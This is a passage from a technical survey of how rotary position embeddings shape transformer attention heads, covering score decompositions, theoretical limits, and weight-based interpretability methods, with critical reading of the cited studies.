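The formula so far describes one query and one key. To describe a head's general behaviour, it helps to separate what its queries and keys have in common from what varies between tokens. What follows is a derivation from the score formula, not an empirical finding. Let $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ be the head's average query and key over a large sample of text, before rotation. Write each query as $q_i = \bar q + \tilde q_i$ and each key as $k_j = \bar k + \tilde k_j$. Multiplying out gives

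$$\sqrt{d_h}\; s_{ij} = \bar q^\top R_{-\Delta} \bar k + \bar q^\top R_{-\Delta} \tilde k_j + \tilde q_i^\top R_{-\Delta} \bar k + \tilde q_i^\top R_{-\Delta} \tilde k_j$$

| Term | Depends on | Effect on attention |
|---|---|---|
| Average query, average key | Distance | Favours certain distances, whatever the tokens are |
| Average query, specific key | Key token and distance | Makes some tokens attract attention from all queries |
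| Specific query, average key | Query token and distance | Changes which distances a particular query token favours |
| Specific query, specific key | Both tokens and distance | Matches content, to a degree that varies with distance |

Only the first term is purely positional. Without rotation, it would add the same constant to all of a query's scores, which does not change the softmax output. The third term would cancel for the same reason, so attention in a NoPE head depends only on the second and fourth terms.

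Heads in a group share the average key $\bar k$, but each has its own average query $\bar q$. The phases in the first term depend on the angle between $\bar q$ and $\bar k$, so one head can favour the previous token while another favours the current one.

The split is exact for any choice of averages, but its interpretation depends on that choice. Attention sinks can have unusual keys, so it may be better to leave them out of the average. From the second layer on, the token-specific parts can also carry positional information that earlier layers wrote into the residual stream. The first term is not the same as the average score at each distance, because neighbouring words are related and so the fourth term doesn't necessarily average to zero.

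Others have used similar splits. *MTraining* (2025) models each key as an average plus a random part with mean zero. Gu and colleagues split each token's representation into a content component and a position component, which also gives four terms. In their formula for RoPE, the same function of distance multiplies all four terms, so even the match between two content components changes with distance. Their split assumes that representations divide this way, whereas the split into averages and remainders needs only a sample of text.

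*TriAttention* measures the relative size of the average part by dividing the length of a head's average query or key vector by the average length of the individual vectors. The ratio shows how closely the vectors point in one direction, and it equals 1 when they all point the same way. In Qwen3-8B, it exceeded 0.95 for about 90% of heads, and the results were nearly identical for mathematics, code and chat. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* likewise reports that queries and keys form tight, separate clusters.

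These values don't show that most heads are positional. A large average in a slow plane adds almost the same amount to every score, and the softmax cancels it, so small differences between tokens can still determine where the head attends.

*TriAttention* runs a more direct test, predicting scores from the first term alone. For all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, it compares the predicted curve with the actual scores at distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in a text of about 10,000 tokens. The mean correlation across heads was above 0.5 for this model, and also for a Qwen2.5 and a Llama 3 model. The first head of the first layer of Qwen3-8B reached 0.72. Distance alone therefore explains a good part of how scores vary over long ranges, but a correlation of 0.72 leaves about half the variance unexplained. The test also can't show whether the first term separates distance 3 from distance 4, because it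 uses at most 14 distances per query.

The first term can also differ between planes. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) plots each plane's average contribution against distance. In its models with standard RoPE, the positional contributions were fairly small and spread over several planes. When the frequencies were learned in training, a single plane dominated. Its curve was nearly purely positional, and it completed a full turn over about 2.2 times the training length.

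Researchers disagree about whether mixing position and content in this way helps a model. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that it does harm. They trained models to find a given character in a string and name the character at a given offset from it, for example three places to the left. Models with RoPE averaged 11% accuracy, while models with their alternative, PoPE, which removes the tokens' influence on the phases, averaged 95%. Gu and colleagues trained six-layer models to classify the distance between two trigger words, and RoPE learned fastest and was the most accurate of the six encodings they tried. The results may be opposite because the first task requires the model to apply a new offset in every example, while the second only requires it to classify the distance. On ordinary text the effect looks much smaller. At 774 million parameters, perplexity (a measure of prediction error)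 was 15.85 with RoPE and 15.45 with PoPE.

### What one head can and cannot compute

Barbero and colleagues prove several results about single heads, and each has a short proof.

Two of them are the results against a general decay with distance. In Proposition 3.1, the key that makes attention peak at a chosen distance $r$ is the query, rotated in each plane by the angle that plane turns over $r$ tokens. All the cosines then equal 1 at distance $r$, and they can't all equal 1 at another distance because no whole number of steps at a rotary frequency adds up to an exact number of full turns. This proves only that such a key vector exists. The trained weights may not produce it for any token, and the peak may be only slightly higher than the values at other distances, as with 1 and 0.9998 in the example.

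Random Gaussian queries and keys have an expected score of zero (Proposition 3.2). The proof relies on the fact that rotating such vectors doesn't change their distribution.

The four-term split helps to explain why Su and colleagues found decay. Their identical, constant queries and keys leave only the first term, with all its phases at zero. The cosines all equal 1 at distance 0 and go out of phase as distance grows, so their sum falls. Proposition 3.2 assumes zero-mean Gaussian vectors, so the first term vanishes. Trained heads have non-zero average queries and keys with their own phases, and *TriAttention* reports that some of the resulting curves peak at short distances and others at long ones.

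No score can fade permanently either. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) proves that, for a fixed query and key, the score is a bounded oscillation with finitely many frequencies. Its mean square over a long enough range is half the sum of the squared amplitudes, so the score keeps returning to substantial values.

The next two results concern heads that put almost all their attention on the previous token. Barbero and colleagues prove in Proposition 5.2 that a NoPE head cannot do this. The proof uses a text with a start token followed by the same word twice. Both copies of the word have the same key, so the second copy's query gives them the same score, and neither can receive more than half the attention. The result applies to a head in isolation. In deeper layers, earlier heads may already have made the two copies different, and Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that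 several NoPE layers together can produce the pattern.

Theorem 5.3 shows that a single RoPE head can attend almost entirely to the previous token. Every token has the same query, and every key is that query turned by one token's rotation. The score is then highest at distance 1. Increasing the norm of the vectors widens the gap between this score and the scores at all other distances, so for any fixed maximum sequence length, the attention on the previous token can come as close to 1 as desired. Because all queries are identical and so are all keys, the construction uses only the first of the four terms.

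One plane is enough for this proof, but only with unrealistic amplitudes, so real heads have to combine planes. In the fast plane from the example, the amplitude would have to be about 29,000 for the previous token to receive 100 times the weight of the token at distance 45. At distance 711, the cosine is within two billionths of 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1.

Jerad and colleagues account for rounding and reach a more limited result than Theorem 5.3: a RoPE head can look back a fixed number of tokens only while the score gap stays above a threshold set by the numerical precision. They also trained small models on artificial languages. One task was to recognise strings that end in a particular symbol, which requires looking at a fixed, short distance. RoPE models stayed perfect up to greater lengths than NoPE models at six of the seven bases tested. When the task was to recognise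 strings that start with a particular symbol, RoPE did worse than NoPE at every base.

The last result, Theorem 6.1, is that a content head with a single rotary plane cannot reliably put nearly all its attention on a target token if the text can be arbitrarily long. Multiples of the plane's frequency come arbitrarily close to every angle. In a long enough text, we can therefore move the target to a distance where its cosine is negative and another token to a distance where its cosine is positive. The target then no longer has the highest score, so its attention weight is at most one half.

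### Content matching at realistic lengths

Theorem 6.1 covers one plane and unlimited length, while real heads have many planes and a maximum length. A short derivation removes the restriction to one plane. If two keys at equal distances from the same query would score differently, the difference between their scores is also a sum of cosines, which averages zero over a long enough range of distances. Since the difference isn't always zero, it must be positive at some distances and negative at others, so the preference for one key over the other eventually reverses, however many planes there are.

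How soon it reverses depends mainly on the slowest planes that the head uses. The table below gives values for a head size of 128 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the maximum for Llama 3.1. The third column shows how much a match in the slowest plane contributes to the score at the far end of the text if it contributes 3 at distance 0. The last column gives the number of planes that turn by less than 90 degrees over the whole text, so a match in them never becomes negative.

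| Setting | Turn of slowest plane (radians) | Match worth 3 at the far end | Planes below a quarter turn, of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 10,000 | 15.1 | −2.52 | 0 |
| Base 500,000 | 0.32 | 2.85 | 8 |
| Base 500,000 with Llama 3.1's rescaling | 0.04 | 3.00 | 18 |

At a base of 10,000, the limit is a practical problem. The slowest plane makes about 2.4 turns, and a match in it first becomes negative after about 13,600 tokens. At a base of 500,000, a match in the same plane would stay positive for about 640,000 tokens, well beyond the model's maximum. The rescaling in Llama 3.1 divides the slowest frequencies by 8, which extends the range further. Theorem 6.1 therefore gives no reason to doubt that content heads exist in current long-context models, provided these heads match in slow planes. Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B concentrates its queries and keys in those planes, and their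 variant p-RoPE removes the limit by not rotating the slowest ones.

Fast-rotating planes can still disturb a match in the slow-rotating ones. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) prove in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that, as the context grows, RoPE attention loses both its bias towards nearby tokens and its consistent preference for one key over another.

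Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, show how to measure this for individual heads without assuming that all planes have similar amplitudes. They treat the contribution of the fast planes, which turn many times within the context, as noise. Its average over distances is close to zero, and its variance is about half the sum of the squared amplitudes. For example, if one key scores 3 higher than another in the slow planes, and eight fast planes each contribute to the difference with an amplitude of 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the lead rarely reverses. A lead of 1 would reverse at roughly one distance in six.

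Reducing the amplitude of the fast planes protects the match but makes neighbouring positions harder to distinguish. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a given score difference can't be both stable and sensitive to a one-token shift beyond some context length. The result applies to one score difference in one head, so a model can partly avoid the conflict by having some heads match content and others track position.

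They also tested the idea on trained models by rescaling the fast planes without further training. The largest accuracy gains among 49 task settings were 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Typical gains may be much smaller, but these results suggest that fast planes affect long-context performance even in models with a large base.

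## Reading a head's role from its weights

An analyst can learn about a GPT-2 head from its QK matrix, $W_Q^\top W_K$, before running any text. In a model with RoPE, this matrix gives correct attention scores only when the query and key are at the same position. This is easy to overlook because code written for GPT-2 computes the matrix for any model without raising an error.

### How the static matrix misleads

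Two heads with identical static QK matrices can attend to different tokens, because the static matrix sums over the rotary planes regardless of their order. Suppose a head matches content in its slowest plane, and we reorder the rows of both its query and key weights in the same way, so that the slowest and fastest planes trade places. The static matrix stays the same, but the match is now in a plane that turns by 1 radian per token. At a distance of 2 tokens, the cosine of the rotation angle is −0.42, so a matching token scores lower than one that doesn't match.

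Training can also produce heads with misleading static matrices. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) trained two-layer models with RoPE on a task that requires induction, and penalised asymmetry in the static matrix. A symmetric matrix gives two words the same score whichever is the query, which suggests a head that compares content. Yet the models developed strong previous-token heads, whose scores varied with distance just as in models trained without the penalty.

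Some published methods leave out the rotation. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) splits each head into separate directions and learns which of them matter for a task. Its formula for the attention score includes the query and key biases, by appending a constant 1 to each token vector, but not the rotation. Applied unchanged to a RoPE model, the formula would describe only how a token attends to itself.

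### Computing the matrix at chosen distances

The direct remedy is to include the rotation by computing $W_Q^\top R_{-\Delta} W_K$ for each distance $\Delta$ of interest. In the first layer, multiplying this matrix by the token embeddings on both sides gives a table of token-pair scores at that distance. If nearly every entry is higher at distance 1 than at distances 2 and 3, the head favours the previous token regardless of which token it is. If the same token pairs score highest at all three distances, the head is matching content. The normalisation layer's learned gain also affects these scores, so Li first multiplies it into the query and key weights.

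For Llama 3 8B, each matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, but we don't have to build it. We can factor the weights once as $W_Q^\top = U_Q T_Q$ and $W_K^\top = U_K T_K$, where $U_Q$ and $U_K$ have orthonormal columns and $T_Q$ and $T_K$ are 128 × 128. Then

$$W_{QK}(\Delta) = U_Q \left(T_Q R_{-\Delta} T_K^\top\right) U_K^\top$$

Only the small matrix in the middle depends on distance, so the head reads from the same two subspaces of the residual stream at every distance. The rotation changes only which query directions pair with which key directions. All query heads in a group share $U_K$ and $T_K$.

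The drawback is that each distance between tokens has its own matrix, so a text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 of them. Breaking these matrices down into interpretable directions gives a different set of directions for each distance.

### One matrix per head

ACC++, the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), traces which earlier components cause a head to attend to a particular token. Its predecessor, ACC, used a separate matrix for each distance between tokens. ACC++ avoids this by moving the rotation into the token vectors.

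The idea is to find a vector that the plain query weights turn into the rotated query. In the notation used here, we need an $x_i^Q$ with $W_Q x_i^Q = R_i W_Q x_i$. Many vectors qualify, because $W_Q$ has far more columns than rows, and the pseudo-inverse $W_Q^+$ picks the shortest. The same works for keys:

$$x_i^Q = W_Q^+ R_i W_Q\, x_i, \qquad x_j^K = W_K^+ R_j W_K\, x_j$$

If $W_Q$ has full rank, then $W_Q W_Q^+$ is the identity, and likewise for $W_K$. The static matrix then gives the correct score for the transformed vectors:

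$$(x_i^Q)^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j^K = (R_i W_Q x_i)^\top (R_j W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{-\Delta} W_K\, x_j$$

Biases work the same way, since adding $W_Q^+ b_Q$ to $x_i$ before the rotation adds exactly $b_Q$ to the query. The construction would be numerically unreliable if the weight matrices were close to losing rank. Franco and colleagues checked for this using the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, and found values below 1,000 throughout their three models.

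With one matrix per head, a single singular value decomposition is enough. It writes the matrix as a sum of terms $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, each pairing a query-side direction $u_k$ with a key-side direction $v_k$. ACC++ splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components and projects each output onto each direction. Every combination of component and direction is a candidate signal. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax and removes them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats this for the attention heads that produced the signals, which gives a graph for one prompt.

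The table gives average graph sizes for indirect object identification and the share of signals that Franco and colleagues count as interpretable. Indirect object identification is the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names.

| Model | Rotated part of each head | Nodes with ACC | Nodes with ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | none | 205 | 85 | 63% |
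| Pythia-160M | a quarter | 123 | 76 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | all | 688 | 87 | 31% |

In Gemma-2 2B, the number of edges fell even further, from 7,086 to 215. Franco and colleagues attribute the smaller graphs to dropping two features of ACC, which chose directions and components separately and replaced the softmax with a linear approximation. Their size is not evidence for the new treatment of rotation, because ACC also computed rotated scores correctly, and the graphs shrank by more than half in GPT-2, which has no rotation.

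Gemma-2 2B also shares keys, with 8 query heads and 4 KV heads per layer according to its published configuration. ACC++ gives each query head its own matrix and singular directions, but both query heads in a group have the same transformed key vectors $x_j^K$.

### What a direction means after rotation

In GPT-2, a singular direction is a fixed direction in the residual stream. In ACC++, it applies to the transformed vectors, and the corresponding direction in the actual stream depends on the token's position:

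$$u_k^\top x_i^Q = \left(W_Q^\top R_i^\top (W_Q^+)^\top u_k\right)^\top x_i$$

The vector in brackets contains $R_i$, the rotation for the absolute position $i$. Moving a whole text 100 positions to the right can therefore change how a score divides between singular directions, even though it changes none of the scores.

For example, take a head with a single plane that turns by 0.01 radians per token, and suppose its singular directions lie along the plane's two axes. Near the start of the text, a query and the key just before it both point along the first axis, so the first direction contributes nearly all of their attention score. If the same pair of words appears 157 tokens later, both vectors have turned by another 90 degrees, and the second direction contributes nearly all of the score instead. In a plane that turns by 1 radian per token, this switch takes less than two tokens. Real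 heads have the same problem, because a direction's contribution is independent of absolute position only if its rank-one matrix commutes with the rotation, and no rank-one matrix commutes with a rotation that turns every plane.

A component's total contribution to a score, summed over all directions, does not depend on absolute position. To test how much the division among directions matters in practice, an analyst can add the same number to every position index and trace the circuit again. In a RoPE model, this shift changes the residual stream only by rounding error, so any difference in the signals comes from the decomposition.

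This also affects how to read the interpretability figures. For each signal, Franco and colleagues searched 32-token passages for the token pairs with the strongest match, and asked a language model to describe what 40 of them had in common. A second model then used the description to tell 20 of these passages from 20 random ones. They counted a signal as interpretable if the second model accepted the matching passages significantly more often than the random ones. This test is lenient, and the median accuracy in Gemma-2 2B was 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

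The formula for finding the passages uses the original residual-stream vectors, but the directions belong to the transformed vectors. If the software follows the formula literally, it will retrieve the wrong passages for heads that use fast planes. That would fit the table, where the share of interpretable signals falls as the rotated part of the head grows. The table can't confirm this explanation, because its three models also differ in size and training data.

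### Phase in each plane

Li keeps the planes separate and looks for the phase that the static matrix lacks. Each plane has two rows of query weights, which we can combine into one complex vector $w_Q^{(t)}$, with the first row as its real part and the second as its imaginary part. With $w_K^{(t)}$ defined in the same way, the plane has a complex matrix of rank one:

$$M_t = w_Q^{(t)}\, \overline{w_K^{(t)}}^{\,\top}$$

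In $W_{QK}(\Delta)$, the real part is multiplied by the cosine of $\theta_t\Delta$ and the imaginary part by the sine, so the static matrix contains only the real parts. When both tokens have the same residual vector, any difference between the scores at distances $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$ comes from the imaginary parts.

Li's main measure nevertheless comes from the eigenvalues $\lambda_r$ of the static matrix:

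$$D = \frac{\sum_r |\mathrm{Im}\,\lambda_r|}{\sum_r |\lambda_r|}$$

$D$ is 0 for a symmetric matrix because its eigenvalues are real, while a matrix that rotates vectors has complex eigenvalues. A previous-token head that uses RoPE can have complex eigenvalues because its keys can be one token's rotation ahead of its queries. If $W_K = R_1 W_Q$ and the rows of $W_Q$ are orthonormal, the nonzero eigenvalues of the static matrix are $e^{\pm i\theta_t}$, which have large imaginary parts for planes that rotate quickly. With learned position vectors, a head can instead find the previous token by matching the vectors of neighbouring positions, which resembles matching content.

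Li computed $D$ for every head in seven models and separately measured how strongly each head attends to the previous token. The last column of the table gives the median percentile of $D$ for the five strongest previous-token heads in each model. A value of 89 means that the median head of the five has a higher $D$ than 89% of the heads in its model. BLOOM-1b1 uses ALiBi, which subtracts from each attention score a penalty that grows with distance.

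| Model | Position scheme | Percentile of $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | learned vectors | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned vectors | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned vectors | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE on a quarter of the dimensions | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on a quarter of the dimensions | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE on all dimensions | 79 |

All three RoPE models rank above the other four. If the percentiles were unrelated to the position scheme, this would happen once in 35 cases (p = 0.029), the lowest p-value possible with seven models. The separation also holds when Li uses the top 1, 3 or 10 heads. The correlation between $D$ and previous-token attention across all heads does not separate the two groups, since it is 0.38 in Llama-3-8B and 0.41 in GPT-Neo-1.3B, a model without RoPE.

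A high $D$ is weak evidence that a single head is positional. A random matrix of the same rank has a $D$ of about 0.61. The strongest previous-token heads in the RoPE models stay close to that value, while the median for all heads falls to between 0.40 and 0.45. A head that training has hardly changed would therefore look positional. Li followed two Pythia models through training and found that the previous-token head acquired its distinctive phase at the same time as its behaviour, so no one could have identified it in advance from its weights.

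Setting $\mathrm{Im}\,M_t$ to zero in one head at a time gives more direct evidence. In each RoPE model, the largest increase in loss on an induction task came from one of the two strongest previous-token heads. The loss rose from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410m, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B, and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama-3-8B. A loss of 0.91 still corresponds to a probability of about 40% for the correct token, so Li's claim that this eliminates induction is overstated for Llama. Previous-token heads can also form without this phase. When Li suppressed it throughout training, small models took about 1.4 times as long to learn the task and developed previous-token heads that used only the cosine terms.

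Llama-3-8B is the only model in the study that rotates all dimensions and the only one that shares keys. Because heads in a group share keys, their values of $D$ are not independent. Li acknowledges that the analysis only partly accounts for this.

### Quantities that survive a change of basis

Models with different weights can compute exactly the same function. If we double a head's queries and halve its keys, its scores stay the same, so neither query length nor key length alone can reveal the head's role. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If a change to the weights alters a measured quantity but not the model's function, the quantity is a property of the chosen weights and not of the function.

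The rule is only useful if we know which changes are allowed. Without RoPE, we can multiply a head's key weights by any invertible matrix $B$ and its query weights by the inverse transpose of $B$. This leaves $d_h^2$ free numbers per head.

For a RoPE model with shared keys, suppose the shared key weights become $B W_K$ and the query weights of head $h$ become $A_h W_Q^h$. With full-rank weights, the scores stay the same for all inputs only if

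$$A_h^\top R_{-\Delta} B = R_{-\Delta} \quad \text{for every } \Delta$$

At distance 0, the condition gives $A_h^\top = B^{-1}$. Substituting this back into the condition gives $R_{-\Delta} B = B R_{-\Delta}$, so $B$ must commute with the rotation. $B$ cannot mix planes, because each plane turns at a different frequency. Within a plane, the only invertible matrices that commute with every rotation are rotations combined with a scaling. $B$ therefore has two free parameters per plane, or $d_h$ in total.

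Sharing keys restricts the changes further. The condition $A_h^\top = B^{-1}$ applies to every query head in the group, so all of them have to change in the same way. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) proves a similar reduction for rotations of the whole head space, from one rotation per query head to one per group. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) combines the effects of RoPE and sharing. For a layer with 32 query heads of size 128, the numbers are:

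| Layer | Free numbers in the query and key weights |
|---|---|
| MHA without RoPE | 32 × 128² = 524,288 |
| GQA with 8 KV heads, without RoPE | 8 × 128² = 131,072 |
| MHA with RoPE | 32 × 128 = 4,096 |
| GQA with 8 KV heads, with RoPE | 8 × 128 = 1,024 |

The weights of a modern layer are therefore much closer to being unique than those of GPT-2, and more of what an analyst can measure in them is meaningful. But the remaining freedom still makes some common measures unreliable, including the cosine similarity between keys. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0), which have two planes each, have a cosine similarity of 0. If we triple the keys in the second plane and divide the queries there by three, the attention scores stay the same, but the cosine similarity drops to −0.8. If we instead divide the keys in that plane by three and triple the queries, it rises to 0.8.

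| Quantity | Unchanged by the allowed changes? |
|---|---|
| QK matrix at any distance | yes |
| Amplitude and phase of a query-key pair in one plane | yes |
| Length of a query or key in one plane | no |
| Cosine similarity of two keys within one plane | yes |
| Cosine similarity of two whole keys | no |
| Ratio of two heads' query lengths in one plane | only if the heads share keys |

As the last row shows, query weights are directly comparable only within a group.

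A simple way to test a new measure is to apply a random allowed change to the weights and compute the measure again. Li did this for $D$, and its value changed only by rounding error. The directions in ACC++ also pass this test, because the static matrix and the transformed token vectors stay the same. In a grouped model, the test has to use the same change for the whole group. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives the condition for the simplest case, a single scale factor.

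RoPE does not restrict the value and output weights. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) notes that they are related as they would be without RoPE, so they still allow any invertible change of basis. Query heads that share values must again share one change of basis per KV head, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out for rotations.

### Measuring how much a head can use position

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, proposes a measure that meets this requirement. It compares how much the QK matrix changes with distance to the size of the static matrix:

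$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{\Delta \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\lVert W_{QK}(\Delta) - W_{QK}(0) \rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_{QK}(0) \rVert_F^2}$$

The set $\mathcal{D}$ contains the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. If $\rho$ is 0, the head's scores are the same at all these distances for any input.

In effect, $\rho$ measures how fast the planes holding most of the head's weight rotate. If all the weight is in one plane, and that plane's two query rows are orthogonal and equally long, each term of the sum is $2 - 2\cos(\theta_t\Delta)$. With a head size of 128, a base of 10,000 and a context of 4,096 tokens, $\rho$ is about 0.02 if that plane is the slowest and 1.9 if it is the fastest.

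In four RoPE models, Bento compared $\rho$ with an induction score measured on repeated random sequences. Induction heads find earlier copies of a token at any distance, so they should have a low $\rho$.

| Model | Rank correlation with induction score | Ten strongest induction heads lie in |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
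| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The correlations are strong for a number computed without any text, but $\rho$ is a poor way to find particular heads. The lowest 30% of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads is about 300 heads, many of which could be content heads that have nothing to do with induction. Bento describes $\rho$ as a measure of capacity, since a head with a high value may still ignore position on a given input. The reported p-values, all below $10^{-40}$, are also too low. According to their published configurations, all of these models except SmolLM2-1.7B share keys between heads, so their heads are not independent observations.

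A more basic problem is that adding the same amount to all of a query's scores changes $\rho$ but not the head's attention. Weights that contribute such a constant make the static matrix larger and so lower $\rho$. Bento argues that weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, discourages such weights. That may not be enough, since many heads have a large average query and key.

Bento also used $\rho$ to choose which heads to modify when extending a model's context. YaRN, an existing method for this, rescales the rotary frequencies of all heads. On Mistral-7B, this raised perplexity on short texts from 7.63 to 19.37. Rescaling only the half of the heads with the highest $\rho$ raised it to 12.92. But changing fewer heads would probably do less damage whichever heads they were, and Bento did not test a random half for comparison.

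### Reading the OV matrix

The OV matrix is easier to read because the model doesn't rotate values. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) introduced MAPS, which uses the vocabulary table of Elhage and colleagues, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$. MAPS makes the table practical to search by starting from a list of relations, such as country to capital. For each relation, Elhelo and Geva collected token pairs like "France" and "Paris" and counted how often attending to the first token put the second among a head's highest-scoring outputs, usually the top 25 of about 130,000 tokens for Llama-3.1. They counted the head as implementing the relation if at least 15% of the pairs passed.

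They applied this to 20 relations in six models, including the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1, and compared the scores with what the heads wrote when the model processed short prompts. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.85 for country to capital and 0.95 for copying names. It was only 0.36 for mapping a word to its last letter, but rose to 0.67 when they forced each head to attend only to the word itself. Removing the heads that MAPS had identified confirmed that they affect the model's output. In Pythia 12B, this lowered accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0, while removing the same number of random heads lowered it only to 95%. The drops were often smaller in the Llama-3.1 models, but for 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than in the comparisons.

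In the Llama-3.1 models, Elhelo and Geva found that heads in the same group often implement the same relation, or that one promotes a word that another suppresses. Their shared values may explain this. If a group's value vectors represent countries well, every head in the group can use that representation. Two heads with similar output matrices then promote the same capital, while a head with the opposite output matrix suppresses it.

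This is better evidence of similar roles within groups than comparing heads before their output matrices, because each table includes the head's own output weights. But it covers only what the heads write. Two heads that both map countries to capitals may attend to different tokens, and one may never attend to a country. MAPS also can't describe operations that don't correspond to pairs of tokens, such as the positional features Elhelo and Geva mention. A previous-token head that passes on whatever word precedes the current one may match none of their relations, so identifying its positional role requires the query and key weights or its activations.

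## Inferring a head's role from the rotary frequencies it uses

The queries and keys that a head computes on real text show which rotary planes it relies on, which gives a quick first guess at its role. Fast planes can separate neighbouring positions, so a head with long query and key vectors in those planes is probably positional. Slow planes preserve a content match over long distances, so a head with long vectors only in slow planes probably matches content, though this inference is much less reliable than the first.

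### Measuring frequency use

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run some texts through the model and record each head's queries and keys.
2. Split every vector into its rotary planes and compute its length (norm) in each one, before or after rotation.
3. Average the lengths over all tokens and plot one row per head, with the planes sorted from fastest to slowest.

Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of queries and keys in each rotary plane of Gemma 7B, using ten quotations from Shakespeare. The model has 16 heads per layer and 128 planes per head. In every layer, queries and keys were much longer on average in the slow planes than in the others. Fast planes had unusually long ones mainly in the first and last layers. The unrotated value vectors showed no such pattern, which suggests that RoPE causes it. Prompts in Italian and Chinese, Python code and sums of large numbers gave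 very similar results for the queries, so a small sample of text is probably enough for a first look.

In the first layer, heads 5 and 8 used fast planes the most, especially in their keys. Their attention patterns showed that head 5 is a diagonal head, where each token attends to itself, and head 8 is a previous-token head. The last layer has a diagonal head that also relies on the fastest planes. Barbero and colleagues call looking for heavy use of fast planes a remarkably consistent way to find positional heads, but they illustrate it with only a few heads and give no error rate.

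The same preference for slow planes appears in Llama 3.1 8B. In its last layer, one of the four query heads in the fourth group uses fast planes much more than the other three, and it is a diagonal head. These four heads share their keys, so the difference could appear only in the queries.

Plots should show each head separately. A layer average in Gemma 7B weights all 16 heads equally, so the slow planes of the other heads can hide a single positional head.

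### From lengths to contributions

The lengths of the query and key in a plane set the amplitude $A_t$, which is the most that the plane can add to or subtract from a score. The plane's actual contribution is $c_t(i,j) = A_t \cos(\theta_t\Delta + \varphi_t)$, which can be positive, negative or zero. To compute it, we take the dot product of the rotated query and key within the plane and divide by $\sqrt{d_h}$. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition without the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, and plots the contributions of all planes for one query and every earlier key.

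The actual value can be far below the limit even in heads with an obvious role. Barbero and colleagues compared whole scores with the product of query and key lengths for the first few tokens of a text. In the first-layer diagonal head, the score of a token with itself reached about 70% to 81% of the limit. In the previous-token head, the score for the previous token reached only 18% to 45%. They expected a larger gap in this head because it has to learn keys that are one token's rotation ahead of its queries in every plane.

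Even the actual contribution can overstate a plane's importance, because the softmax cancels any part of it that is the same for every key. A better measure is the spread of $c_t(i,j)$ across the keys available to one query, such as its standard deviation.

### The apostrophe head

One head that Barbero and colleagues studied in Gemma 7B uses both fast and slow planes. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token of the text, a special marker. In "I'm", for example, "m" attends to the apostrophe. Its attention scores are about 7 for an apostrophe directly before the query, about 2 for the first token, and between 0 and −12 for everything else.

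According to Barbero and colleagues, the fast planes detect the apostrophe at the previous position, and one slow plane handles the default behavior. The slow plane rotates about 0.0002 radians per token, or roughly a quarter turn over the model's context of about 8,000 tokens. They report the average query and keys in this plane, which we can use to calculate the values below (before division by $\sqrt{d_h} = 16$).

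| Key | Product of lengths | Contribution at distance 0 | Contribution at distance 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token | 141 | −85 | −106 |
| First token | 34 | +25 | +21 |

The plane directs attention away from ordinary tokens, although a plot of key lengths would suggest the opposite, because their keys are about four times as long as the first token's. At short distances, the plane's contributions to the two scores differ by 6.9 after division by 16, which by itself would give the first token about 1,000 times the attention weight of an ordinary token. The plane lowers the scores of apostrophes like those of other ordinary tokens, so the other planes have to make up for this when the head attends to an apostrophe.

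Barbero and colleagues take this head as evidence that slow planes carry semantic information. The evidence is fairly weak, because the plane separates only the first token from the rest. Ordinary tokens all have about the same key in that plane, so it can't distinguish an apostrophe from a noun.

They also trained 2-billion-parameter models on Wikipedia with some planes left unrotated. Validation perplexity was 4.463 with standard RoPE and 4.441 with the slowest quarter of the planes unrotated, which fits the view that rotating those planes is of little use. Leaving the fastest quarter unrotated, so that the fastest remaining plane turned by only 0.1 radians per token, gave 4.459. This was also slightly better than standard RoPE, though on a second dataset it was slightly worse. Models trained without the fastest rotations can apparently do without them, so the link between fast planes and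 positional heads is something standard RoPE models learn rather than a requirement of attention.

### Slow planes that suppress distant tokens

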